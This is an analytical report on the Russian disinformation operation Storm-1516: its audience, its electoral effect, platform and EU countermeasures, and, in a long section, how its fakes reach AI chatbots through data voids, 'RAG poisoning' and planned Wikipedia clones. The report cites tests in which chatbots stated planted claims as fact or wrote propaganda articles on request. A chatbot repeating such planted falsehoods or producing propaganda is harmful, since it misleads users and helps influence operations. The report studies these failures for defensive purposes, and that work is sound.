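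This may explain why VIGINUM reached two different conclusions within a few months. In *Guerre en Ukraine* (February 2025), it judged that the reach of several Russian operations remained "relatively limited" despite considerable resources. In May it described Storm-1516 as "particularly" effective in spreading anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western stories to Western audiences, according to AFP's *France says dozens of disinformation attacks came from Russia* (2025). Storm-1516 could be better than most Russian operations at getting attention without being better at changing minds.

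### What happens after someone sees a fake

#### Noticing and remembering

Asking people whether they remember a fake is not a very reliable way to measure how many saw it. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow tested this for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017) by surveying 1,208 American adults shortly after the vote. About 15 percent said they remembered seeing a typical false headline from the campaign, and 8 percent said they had seen and believed it. The results were almost the same, 14 and 8 percent, for false headlines that the researchers had made up for the survey.

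A survey about the Bugatti or the yachts would therefore need a control, such as a question about a purchase that the researchers made up themselves. Otherwise the researchers could mistake a general belief that Zelensky is corrupt for a memory of a particular fake. Nobody appears to have published such a survey about Storm-1516's stories.

#### Believing

Reading one DC Weekly article could increase agreement with its main claim, but repetition may matter more. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), by Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand, found that people rated false headlines as slightly more accurate if they had seen them before, even when the headlines carried a warning. Repetition did not have this effect on plainly impossible statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square. The claim that Zelensky bought a villa is false but possible, so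 repetition could make it more believable. However, the experiments repeated the same headlines, while Storm-1516 usually repeats a theme with a new villa or car.

#### Sharing

People also share things they don't believe. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a false headline about 500 migrants arrested with suicide vests. Only 16 percent of the Republicans in the study rated it accurate, but 51 percent would consider sharing it. The researchers concluded that people often share without thinking about accuracy, even though most say they value it. So the 5,087 posts about the townhouse don't show that 5,087 people believed the story. Some of the people who posted may have found it funny, or enjoyed attacking Zelensky.

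#### Voting

The most relevant study of voting concerns Prigozhin's troll factory, the Internet Research Agency. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) published it in *Nature Communications* as *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and matched the answers with posts from the accounts each user followed. They could then compare how opinions changed among users who could have seen many Russian posts and those who could have seen few or none.

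One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The most exposed were mainly people who strongly identified as Republicans, so many of them had probably already decided how to vote. Russian posts made up a small part of the political material in people's feeds, far less than posts from news organisations and American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

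The study could have missed a small effect, and it did not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats. It also measured what could have appeared in someone's feed, not what they read. Its results may not apply to Storm-1516, because the troll factory's staff often posted opinions rather than invented scandals. X also now shows users many posts from accounts they don't follow, which makes exposure harder to estimate from a list of followed accounts.

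Exposure to Storm-1516's fakes is probably uneven too, because the network depends on partisan influencers, whose followers are likely to dislike its targets already. The fakes can please these followers or make them angrier, but will rarely change how they vote.

### Did the fakes move German voters?

The summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* suggests that disinformation probably moved voters "on the margin", though it says the direct impact is hard to measure. It also mentions that the AfD doubled its share of the vote in Germany, but that result is poor evidence that disinformation moved voters.

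The AfD doubled its share of the vote, from a little over 10 percent in 2021 to almost 21 percent in February 2025, as the political scientist J. Nicholas Ziegler noted on the podcast Trending Globally. But most of that rise came before the network's campaign. The AfD was already polling at around 20 percent in the summer of 2023, when Storm-1516 was just beginning. In November 2024, the operators started registering their websites for the German election, and that December they released the first fake about Robert Habeck.

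Polls had pointed to this result. spiked's *‘Germans are furious’*, an interview published four days before the vote, described the AfD as "set to double its vote share". The historian Katja Hoyer attributed voters' anger to the economy, migration and climate policy. The host of Trending Globally said the AfD did slightly worse than some people had predicted.

The parties' results don't match the pattern of attacks well either. Of the two main targets, the Greens lost about three percentage points compared with 2021, but the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party gained more than four. The Social Democrats, who were not a main target, lost more than nine. But this comparison can't rule out that the campaign had an effect.

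Support for the AfD fell during part of 2024 and then recovered, so the fakes could have contributed to the recovery. Germans cast about 50 million valid votes, so moving the AfD's share by one percentage point would have required roughly 500,000 votes. A shift of a few thousand votes is much more plausible, but no election study could separate it from the effects of everything else that happened that winter. Testing the idea would require surveying the same voters before and after the campaign and recording which fakes they saw.

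### The case for slow damage

Some analysts think the fakes are more likely to affect public attitudes than election results. In a May 2025 commentary, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, described Storm-1516 as designed to "corrode trust" and gradually change public feeling in Europe and North America. The podcast summary compares the fakes to "small doses of poison in the water supply". On this view, someone might forget the claims about the townhouse and the yachts but still feel that Zelensky steals.

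The experiments on repetition make this plausible, though they measured small effects over a short time. Trust in governments and news media can fall for many reasons, and in most studies a slow effect would look almost the same as no effect. Researchers could look for it by following the same people for several years and comparing those who see posts from the network's distributors with similar people who don't.

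The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, argues that Russia's main effort is to shape its opponents' decisions, and that Russia has done this effectively. A fake can serve that purpose without a large audience if it reaches the people making the decisions. The yacht story reached members of Congress while they were debating aid to Ukraine, and Zelensky had to rebut it in person.

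This is better evidence of influence than any view count, but it doesn't show that the fake changed a vote in Congress. JD Vance gave other reasons for opposing the aid. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine and related needs in April 2024, after months of delay due in large part to a dispute over the American border.

### Who gains from exaggeration

People who run influence operations have an incentive to overstate their success because they have to justify their budgets. The leaked report on the Dubai apartment has a creation date of 9 June 2025, five days after the video appeared online. It estimates that the material could have reached 86 million views, 21 million of them among English speakers. That total is more than the Ukrainian center counted for all 191 Russian operations. The report also attributes more than 10 million views to 19 "project contractors". This figure is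 easier to believe, since Schemes found two posts with about 3.5 million views between them.

In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, similarly argued that the Social Design Agency's staff misled the Kremlin about how well their work on Doppelganger was going, and that alarmed Western coverage helped them. Dougan may have benefited in the same way. In December 2025, the month the EU sanctioned him, Russia gave him a medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week. The medal suggests that somebody in Moscow thought his work was worth rewarding, but it isn't evidence that the work persuaded anyone.

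Western companies and officials can also gain when the threat looks large. Maitland and Lee describe Storm-1516 as "more prolific and harmful". Their count of false claims supports "prolific" but does not measure harm. Readers must give their contact details to download the report, and the page invites them to ask about working with NewsGuard. Government agencies that monitor foreign interference may find it easier to defend their budgets, and journalists like a dramatic subject. The Ukrainian Week suggests that Storm-1516's reputation as one of Russia's most powerful operations may partly come from researchers having studied it in unusual detail.

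These interests are a better reason to distrust claims about harm or influence than to distrust view counts, because outsiders can't check those claims as easily as they can check the views on a post that is still online. The interests don't make a particular figure wrong, and someone who sells monitoring also has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

#### Graphika's check of the "Russian bots" claims

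Exaggeration can also come from people who want to believe that their opponents aren't real. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that supposedly Russian-run accounts supporting the AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet. Six of the most widely shared posts together had 6.3 million views, more than the fake about the anti-corruption bureau.

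Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced much of the evidence to a web traffic chart from the infrastructure company Cloudflare. Automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the program Yandex uses to index websites for its search engine, not from social media accounts. One post with 674,000 views put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party.

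Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted another chart showing activity around the AfD falling by 30 percent and then by 56 percent. The chart named no platform or source. Zdechovský called it telling "if confirmed", but *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day and reported in its headline that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

Graphika compared the AfD-related communities it tracks on Sunday 11 October with the previous Sunday:

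| | 4 October | 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 |

The number of posts fell by 4 percent. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent, so the drop was ordinary. None of the communities named in the posts lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

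The check undermines the idea that the strikes had exposed much of the AfD's online support as Russian. It doesn't prove that there are no Russian-run accounts around the AfD, because such accounts could operate without Yandex's data centres. Storm-1516's distributors also include people outside Russia, such as Daniel Gugger, who would have had no reason to stop posting. Graphika sells this kind of analysis, and its findings here made the threat look smaller.

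## How the fakes get into the answers of AI chatbots

AI chatbots have repeated Storm-1516's stories as fact and cited its fake newspapers as sources, but it is unclear how often. Rates in tests of chatbots on Russian disinformation range from 5 to about 70 percent, largely because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Only a few of the tests concern Storm-1516.

### Training and live search

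Companies train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If a collection contains many articles about a villa that Zelensky supposedly bought, the model may learn to connect him with the villa and later repeat the claim without looking anything up. This takes time, because a model can learn a story this way only from text collected after the story came out.

Many chatbots now search the web when a user asks a question and write the answer from the pages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A false article can therefore appear in an answer as soon as a search engine lists it. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls planting pages where chatbots will find them "RAG poisoning".

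Most tests allow web search, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of search. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the Institute of the Estonian Language tested models without web search. It asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did best, while those of the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model also scored the answers, which could have favoured other Claude models, though disinformation experts had checked its scoring. The questions covered Russian propaganda in general, not Storm-1516 specifically.

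### Why an invented scandal creates a data void

A data void is a topic on which few or no reliable pages exist. Before Storm-1516 claimed that Zelensky had bought the Vuni Palace hotel in Cyprus, nobody had reason to write about him and the hotel together. After that, almost every page that mentioned both came from the network or from somebody repeating the story, so a search for the two names would mostly find the fake.

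*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives this example, along with the Tuscan villa and the yacht My Legacy. Chatbots also repeat stories about invented people. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine, and several chatbots repeated the claim. Nobody has linked the Hansen story to Storm-1516, but the network's own invented witnesses create the same problem.

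Fact-checks can give chatbots reliable information about a fake. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about Zelensky's yachts in 2024, nearly all of them refuted the story and cited fact-checks. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, has also found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot is therefore probably most likely to repeat a fake in the first few days after it appears, which is also when people who have just seen the story on X might ask whether it is true.

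### Tests with Storm-1516's stories

In 2024, NewsGuard ran the best-known test of Storm-1516's stories. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes how analysts tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from Dougan's network, which then had 167 websites. For each story, they asked every chatbot a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the story was true, and requested text that a propagandist could use.

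| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the story as fact | 152 | 27% |
| Repeated it with a caution | 29 | 5% |
| Debunked it | 245 | 43% |
| Declined or gave no useful answer | 144 | 25% |

NewsGuard's headline figure of 32 percent combines the first two rows. When NewsGuard asked neutrally about "Greg Robertson", a nonexistent Secret Service agent who had supposedly found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home, several chatbots confirmed the story and cited the network's fake Flagstaff and Houston newspapers. One chatbot said the fake Chicago paper had "a reputation for accuracy".

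However, a third of the prompts asked for disinformation outright. Eight of the ten chatbots wrote a local news article about the invented CIA troll farm in Kyiv when asked. This could help a propagandist, but it doesn't mean the same chatbots would mislead someone who asked an honest question. Sadeghi gives no separate totals for the three kinds of prompt. The results are also more than two years old, and the models have changed a lot since.

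In December 2025, NewsGuard again reported that chatbots were repeating Storm-1516's claims and citing its sites, according to The Odessa Journal. The Journal's summary doesn't include figures for how often they did this.

#### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The closest recent test is *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos. It examined how five models handled 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which publishes Storm-1516 stories. The models were questioned in English, German and French and gave 3,000 answers.

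*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in 16.6 percent of the answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. One OpenAI model cited the foundation as evidence for the claim that Ukraine was putting processed human meat on the market.

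The 30.9 percent measures a less serious failure, since an answer can leave out the warning without repeating anything false. OpenAI objected that its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with the foundation's articles than of what most users saw in July 2026.

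### Tests with other Russian sites

Many of the figures journalists quote are about the Pravda network, a group of sites separate from Storm-1516 that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

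The Pravda network isn't completely separate from Storm-1516, because it writes almost nothing itself and copies what other propagandists publish, which can include Storm-1516's stories. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim that closely resembles the mannequin video Storm-1516 released in May 2024.

In May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same claims from other propaganda sources. A month later NewsGuard (2025) reported a failure rate of 40 percent for 11 chatbots. That figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones because it covers false claims about all kinds of news and counts unanswered questions as failures.

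#### The 2026 test with NPR

NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR got much better results in July 2026, when they asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

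The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on more than half. NPR does not say how many of the 15 stories came from Storm-1516. One was a fake *Le Point* report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. This fake could equally be Matryoshka's work. Meta's chatbot attributed the report to the real magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

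#### The Global Disinformation Index study

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), an organisation that assesses disinformation risks. GDI looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream media hardly cover, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them, with web search. It analysed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of these answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

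But GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even when it adds a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 percent. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of those answers and Mistral in 48 percent, or about 20 percent and 34 percent of all 128 answers.

One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered differently each of the eight times the researchers asked, from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

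The Estonian test had ranked Anthropic's Claude models far above Mistral's. When the models had web search and the topics were chosen for their lack of good sources, the two companies' models repeated claims equally often but presented them differently. The two tests used different model versions and questions, but the results suggest that good training doesn't stop a model from passing on what it finds in a data void, though it may make the model more likely to add a warning.

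GDI's examples involve Russian state media and the Defence Ministry, and nothing published from the study ties its results to Storm-1516.

### The case against deliberate seeding

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion. They tested the theory of "LLM grooming", that Russian propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that AI models will absorb them. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

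The type of question mattered a great deal:

| Questions | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on well-known claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites on well-known topics too. Instead, the chatbots cited them when there was little else to find. The sites also copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would focus on obscure subjects.

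This is a good argument about the Pravda network, but it applies less well to Storm-1516. Storm-1516's stories usually have their own invented witness, purchase or document, so they create data voids even if the operators aren't thinking about chatbots. Deliberate seeding and data voids can also occur together, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody could create a void on purpose. Their sample was small, and Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, so the results depend heavily on which chatbots they chose.

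### How the questions drive the results

The *Misinformation Review* study and NewsGuard's March 2025 audit shared five questions and took place weeks apart, but they found rates of 5 and 33 percent. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing its full list, and mixing false answers with answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. But Sadeghi writes that the chatbots repeated the Pravda claims "as fact" a third of the time. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the complete answers. AI companies may also have corrected some failures after NewsGuard published them. When NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

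The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots use. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes ISD's test of four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. Russian state-linked sources appeared in almost a quarter of the answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10 percent of the answers to neutral questions.

GDI chose topics on which it expected chatbots to do badly, so its 70 percent figure is a reasonable estimate for claims with almost no reliable coverage, but not for everything people ask about Russia. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

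That objection is fair for an average user, but less so for someone who has just watched a Storm-1516 video, because they will probably ask about the specific villa or witness in it. Only the AI companies know how often people ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish summary data.

The language of the question may matter too. Alyukov and colleagues, like NPR, asked only in English. NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and other testers found them especially prone to citing Pravda sites in languages such as Finnish and Danish. Storm-1516 has run at least 18 sites in Armenian, where reliable pages are scarcer than in English, so the English results may understate the risk for Armenian users.

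### The Social Design Agency's plans for AI

The leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a contractor for Russia's Presidential Administration, contain the clearest written evidence of a plan to influence chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the plan, called Project 2026, for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what people and chatbots find.

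According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January 2026, 200,000 web pages already existed. The document set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The agency cannot train another company's model directly, so it probably meant putting text where the platforms would collect or find it. The document doesn't name the websites, so it is impossible to check whether they exist or whether any chatbot has used them. The agency also has a record of overstating its success.

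The evidence is better for part of the Armenian plan. A proposal from April was to clone Wikipedia, host the copy in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and insert pro-Russian passages into the most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January, with pages copied from Wikipedia. An American-registered company with an office in Turkey hosted one of them. Their provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after the Armenian election.

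Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. A copy meant for chatbots would need fewer loyal readers than an ordinary encyclopedia, but it would still have to rank high enough in search results for a chatbot to find it.

### Does Storm-1516 aim at chatbots?

The agency's files track the success of Storm-1516 stories, and both the agency and Storm-1516 have links to Sofiya Zakharova. But no published document assigns the AI work to Storm-1516, so the agency's plans are not evidence of what Storm-1516's operators intend.

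The most direct evidence of a plan to influence chatbots is a remark by Dougan, who had worked on the operation. At the Moscow round table in January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Two days later the operators registered the 35 American-themed sites that they mostly filled with rewritten news. That text could have served as AI training material, but Recorded Future has a simpler explanation, that the operators were holding the sites in reserve. Dougan's remark may also have been a boast, since he liked to impress officials, and his role in running the websites had probably shrunk by then. Hock's short account of his hacked files mentions no plan to influence chatbots.

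Miller and colleagues see signs of intent in the way the Foundation to Battle Injustice and related sites publish. They found the foundation's material behind 437 different links, which could make one source look like several. They also found that 98 percent of the pages they checked let AI crawlers, the programs that collect web text, copy them without limit, but this is weak evidence of intent. Web pages are generally open to crawlers unless the owner blocks them, and publishers who want readers to find them through Google have the same reason to leave them open.

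The evidence for the Pravda network's intentions is also indirect. A witness told a House of Commons committee that it publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, and said "we surmise" that the purpose is to fill language models with propaganda. That volume would be hard to explain if the articles were meant only for human readers.

Since 2025, Storm-1516's operators have usually set up a throwaway site for each story, as gnidaproject found, and relied on influencers to spread it. Someone trying to get text into AI training data would do better to keep the sites online for years. Sadeghi considers the Pravda network's effort to influence chatbots deliberate, but thinks chatbots repeat Storm-1516 stories as an unintended result of how widely the stories spread. That seems the most likely explanation for most cases found so far, though the operators have good reason to welcome the extra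 audience.

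## What platforms and governments have done against it

No measure so far has visibly reduced the number of fakes Storm-1516 produces. Some have probably limited how far a particular fake spread, but most came after the fake had already reached its audience.

### Account bans on X

While Bloomberg was investigating, X removed about 20 accounts that often spread the network's fakes, according to the summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*. X also banned Johnny Midnight, the most active distributor, after Bloomberg contacted the company, but restored the account a week later. Meduza writes that X did not comment on the reversal. The timing suggests that X acted because reporters had asked, but outsiders can't tell whether it later decided the ban was a mistake.

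Even a lasting ban may not end a distributor's role. Shortly before the 2024 election, X indefinitely suspended Simeon Boikov, the activist in Sydney who paid an American to post a fake. About a year later, Gnida Project found that Daniel Gugger had forwarded Storm-1516 material to his Telegram channel from Boikov's personal account. Boikov had lost his audience on X, where the fakes spread most, but could still supply material to other people.

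On 14 October 2026, before the midterms, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia, as Sunil (2026) reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*. X described its job as keeping political conversation "authentic, open, and safe", but did not say how many of the accounts were Russian. Six days later, a previously idle account posted the false accusation against James Talarico, so X had little to detect. X had less excuse for missing ROYALMRBADNEWS, a regular distributor that was still active that month.

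X also publishes much less about its takedowns than it once did. Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts from networks it removed. In October 2022 it released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes. Without such data on the 13,000 accounts, nobody outside X can tell whether any belonged to Storm-1516 or whether people read their posts.

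### How a community note comes to be shown

X relies heavily on community notes to correct false posts, but fewer than a fifth of the fakes Bloomberg identified had one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors need a verified phone number and six months on X, and must rate other people's notes before writing their own. A note needs at least five ratings before X will consider showing it.

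A simple majority is not enough. X looks for agreement among people who usually disagree, and infers who they are from their past ratings. In simplified form, its model treats each rating as

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, iₙ is the note's own score, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. X shows the note if iₙ is high enough.

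Suppose supporters of Ukraine like a note about Zelensky's supposed villa and opponents reject it. The model attributes the supporters' approval to their viewpoint, so the note's own score stays low. This stops one political camp from using notes against the other, but it also makes it hard to get notes on the divisive subjects Storm-1516 chooses.

#### Delays and disappearing notes

Reaching agreement on a note takes time. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites another study in which the average for helpful notes was 26 hours. A typical note may be quicker, since a few very late ones can raise an average, but the Bugatti video had about 18 million views within 24 hours.

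Most proposed notes never appear on X, and only 11.5 percent of those Razuvayevskaya and colleagues studied reached agreement on publication. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never got one that raters accepted as helpful. The rate of just under 20 percent for Storm-1516's fakes might therefore be better than usual. But this comparison makes X look better than it should, because volunteers also propose notes on opinions and true statements, whereas everything on Bloomberg's list was false.

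Community Notes can also disappear after X has shown them. Bloomberg examined 2,674 notes about Russia and Ukraine from 2024 and found that more than 40 percent had later vanished, according to MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X*. On posts by Russian officials and state media, 229 of 392 notes disappeared. Pro-Russian users may have voted them down together, but ordinary disagreement could produce the same result.

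Community Notes help when they appear in time. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that they cut reposts by nearly half and replies and quotes by more than 30 percent. But they can also bring the post's author new followers, particularly if the account is small.

#### Notes written by AI

X has tried to speed up the process with AI. It began letting bots write notes in mid-2025, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers".

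In February 2026 X added "collaborative notes", which its chatbot Grok drafts and volunteers help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions produced by early May. Revision improved the notes, but they reached the public less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few volunteers rated them. X's system also rejects collaborative drafts that are not in English, so they are little help to someone who sees a fake in French or German.

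AI can write a correction in minutes, but people still have to agree on it. Nobody has published data on whether the share of Storm-1516 fakes with a note has risen since AI note writers became common.

### TikTok, Meta and YouTube

There is no comparable figure for other platforms, so we cannot rank platforms by how well they handle Storm-1516. Bloomberg found that the fakes spread mainly on X. This may be because enforcement is weaker there or because that is where the network's influencers have their followers.

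YouTube and TikTok have removed some of the network's videos, but copies survived elsewhere. Bloggers who lose a channel can also continue on other platforms. The blogger known as Sanya Florida had more than 1.2 million YouTube subscribers before his channel came down in January 2023. Gnida Project later found that he had close to a million followers on Telegram, where he was one of the main distributors of Storm-1516 material.

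Meta seems to have done more than X against some foreign networks. DiResta writes that her Stanford team found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. But in *Disinformation update: Storm-1516 almost tunnel-focused on Armenia*, Gnida Project reports that somebody used Facebook advertisements to promote at least one English-language Storm-1516 fake about Ukraine. Because Meta sells the advertising space, it could have stopped the advertisements before anyone saw them.

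Other platforms are moving towards X's method. Meta announced in early 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in favour of community notes, and TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. They are likely to face the same delays if they also wait for contributors with opposing views to agree.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of disinformation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The law does not require platforms to delete every false story.

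The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was for three breaches listed in EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), not for spreading disinformation. X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts it had verified, its advertising database was not transparent enough, and it did not give researchers access to public data.

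All three matter indirectly for Storm-1516. Johnny Midnight's paid checkmark, for example, may make the account look more trustworthy. An advertising database can show who paid to promote a fake, and researchers need data to count fakes and find the accounts that spread them.

X has promised to improve its advertising database and researchers' access. The European Commission accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow, so it is too early to judge the results.

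#### X's challenge and American support

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Brett Shumate, a senior department official, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the fine in court.

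TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising database by promising changes, and the Commission closed that case on the day it fined X, Chan reported. But in October 2025 the Commission had provisionally found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to data. In December 2026 it also provisionally found that Meta was doing too little against scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. That case is about fraud, but Meta also needs to know who is behind an advertisement to stop political fakes.

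#### The disinformation inquiry

The European Commission opened the inquiry most relevant to Storm-1516 in December 2023, to examine how X handles illegal content and information manipulation. In January 2026 it extended the inquiry to X's recommender systems, which choose the posts people see, and opened a separate one into Grok. The first inquiry is still unfinished after three years, with no known decision on information manipulation.

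The law professor Suzanne Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act at all. Users had made sexualised images of children with Grok, which are far more clearly illegal than a false story about a politician. Yet none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). A company that can leave its own chatbot out of its risk assessment could also understate the risk from a Russian influence network.

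The EU has a faster tool for elections, a rapid response system that connects platforms with regulators and national governments. The Commission activated it before Bulgaria's April 2026 election at the caretaker government's request, according to DFRLab's *Kremlin-aligned actors targeted Bulgarian vote with EU interference claims* (2026). The candidate Moscow favoured won, but voters had other reasons to choose him, so the result doesn't show that the system failed.

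### Whether sanctions reduced the output

The United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024, and the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan on 15 December 2025. Storm-1516's output rose after both dates.

Four weeks after the American sanctions, the operators registered 35 new websites. In the first quarter of 2026, just after the EU's sanctions, they produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. There is no sign that the operation had trouble continuing, though it might have grown faster without sanctions.

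Sanctions freeze assets abroad and restrict travel and business, so they have limited effect on Korovin and Dougan, who live in Russia, and on an operation that costs little to run. Dougan had also lost much of his importance by the time the EU sanctioned him. Sanctions could matter more to a Western company that rents out servers or an influencer with a European bank account.

On 16 November 2026 the EU added the Social Design Agency and 24 of its staff to the list Dougan is on. The agency had been under other EU sanctions since 2023 and was still planning new campaigns in 2026. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that this list gives the EU further options, including bans on transactions involving servers and network equipment. Such a ban could do more than freezing another bank account if it stops foreign companies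 from supplying the equipment.

### The closed American offices

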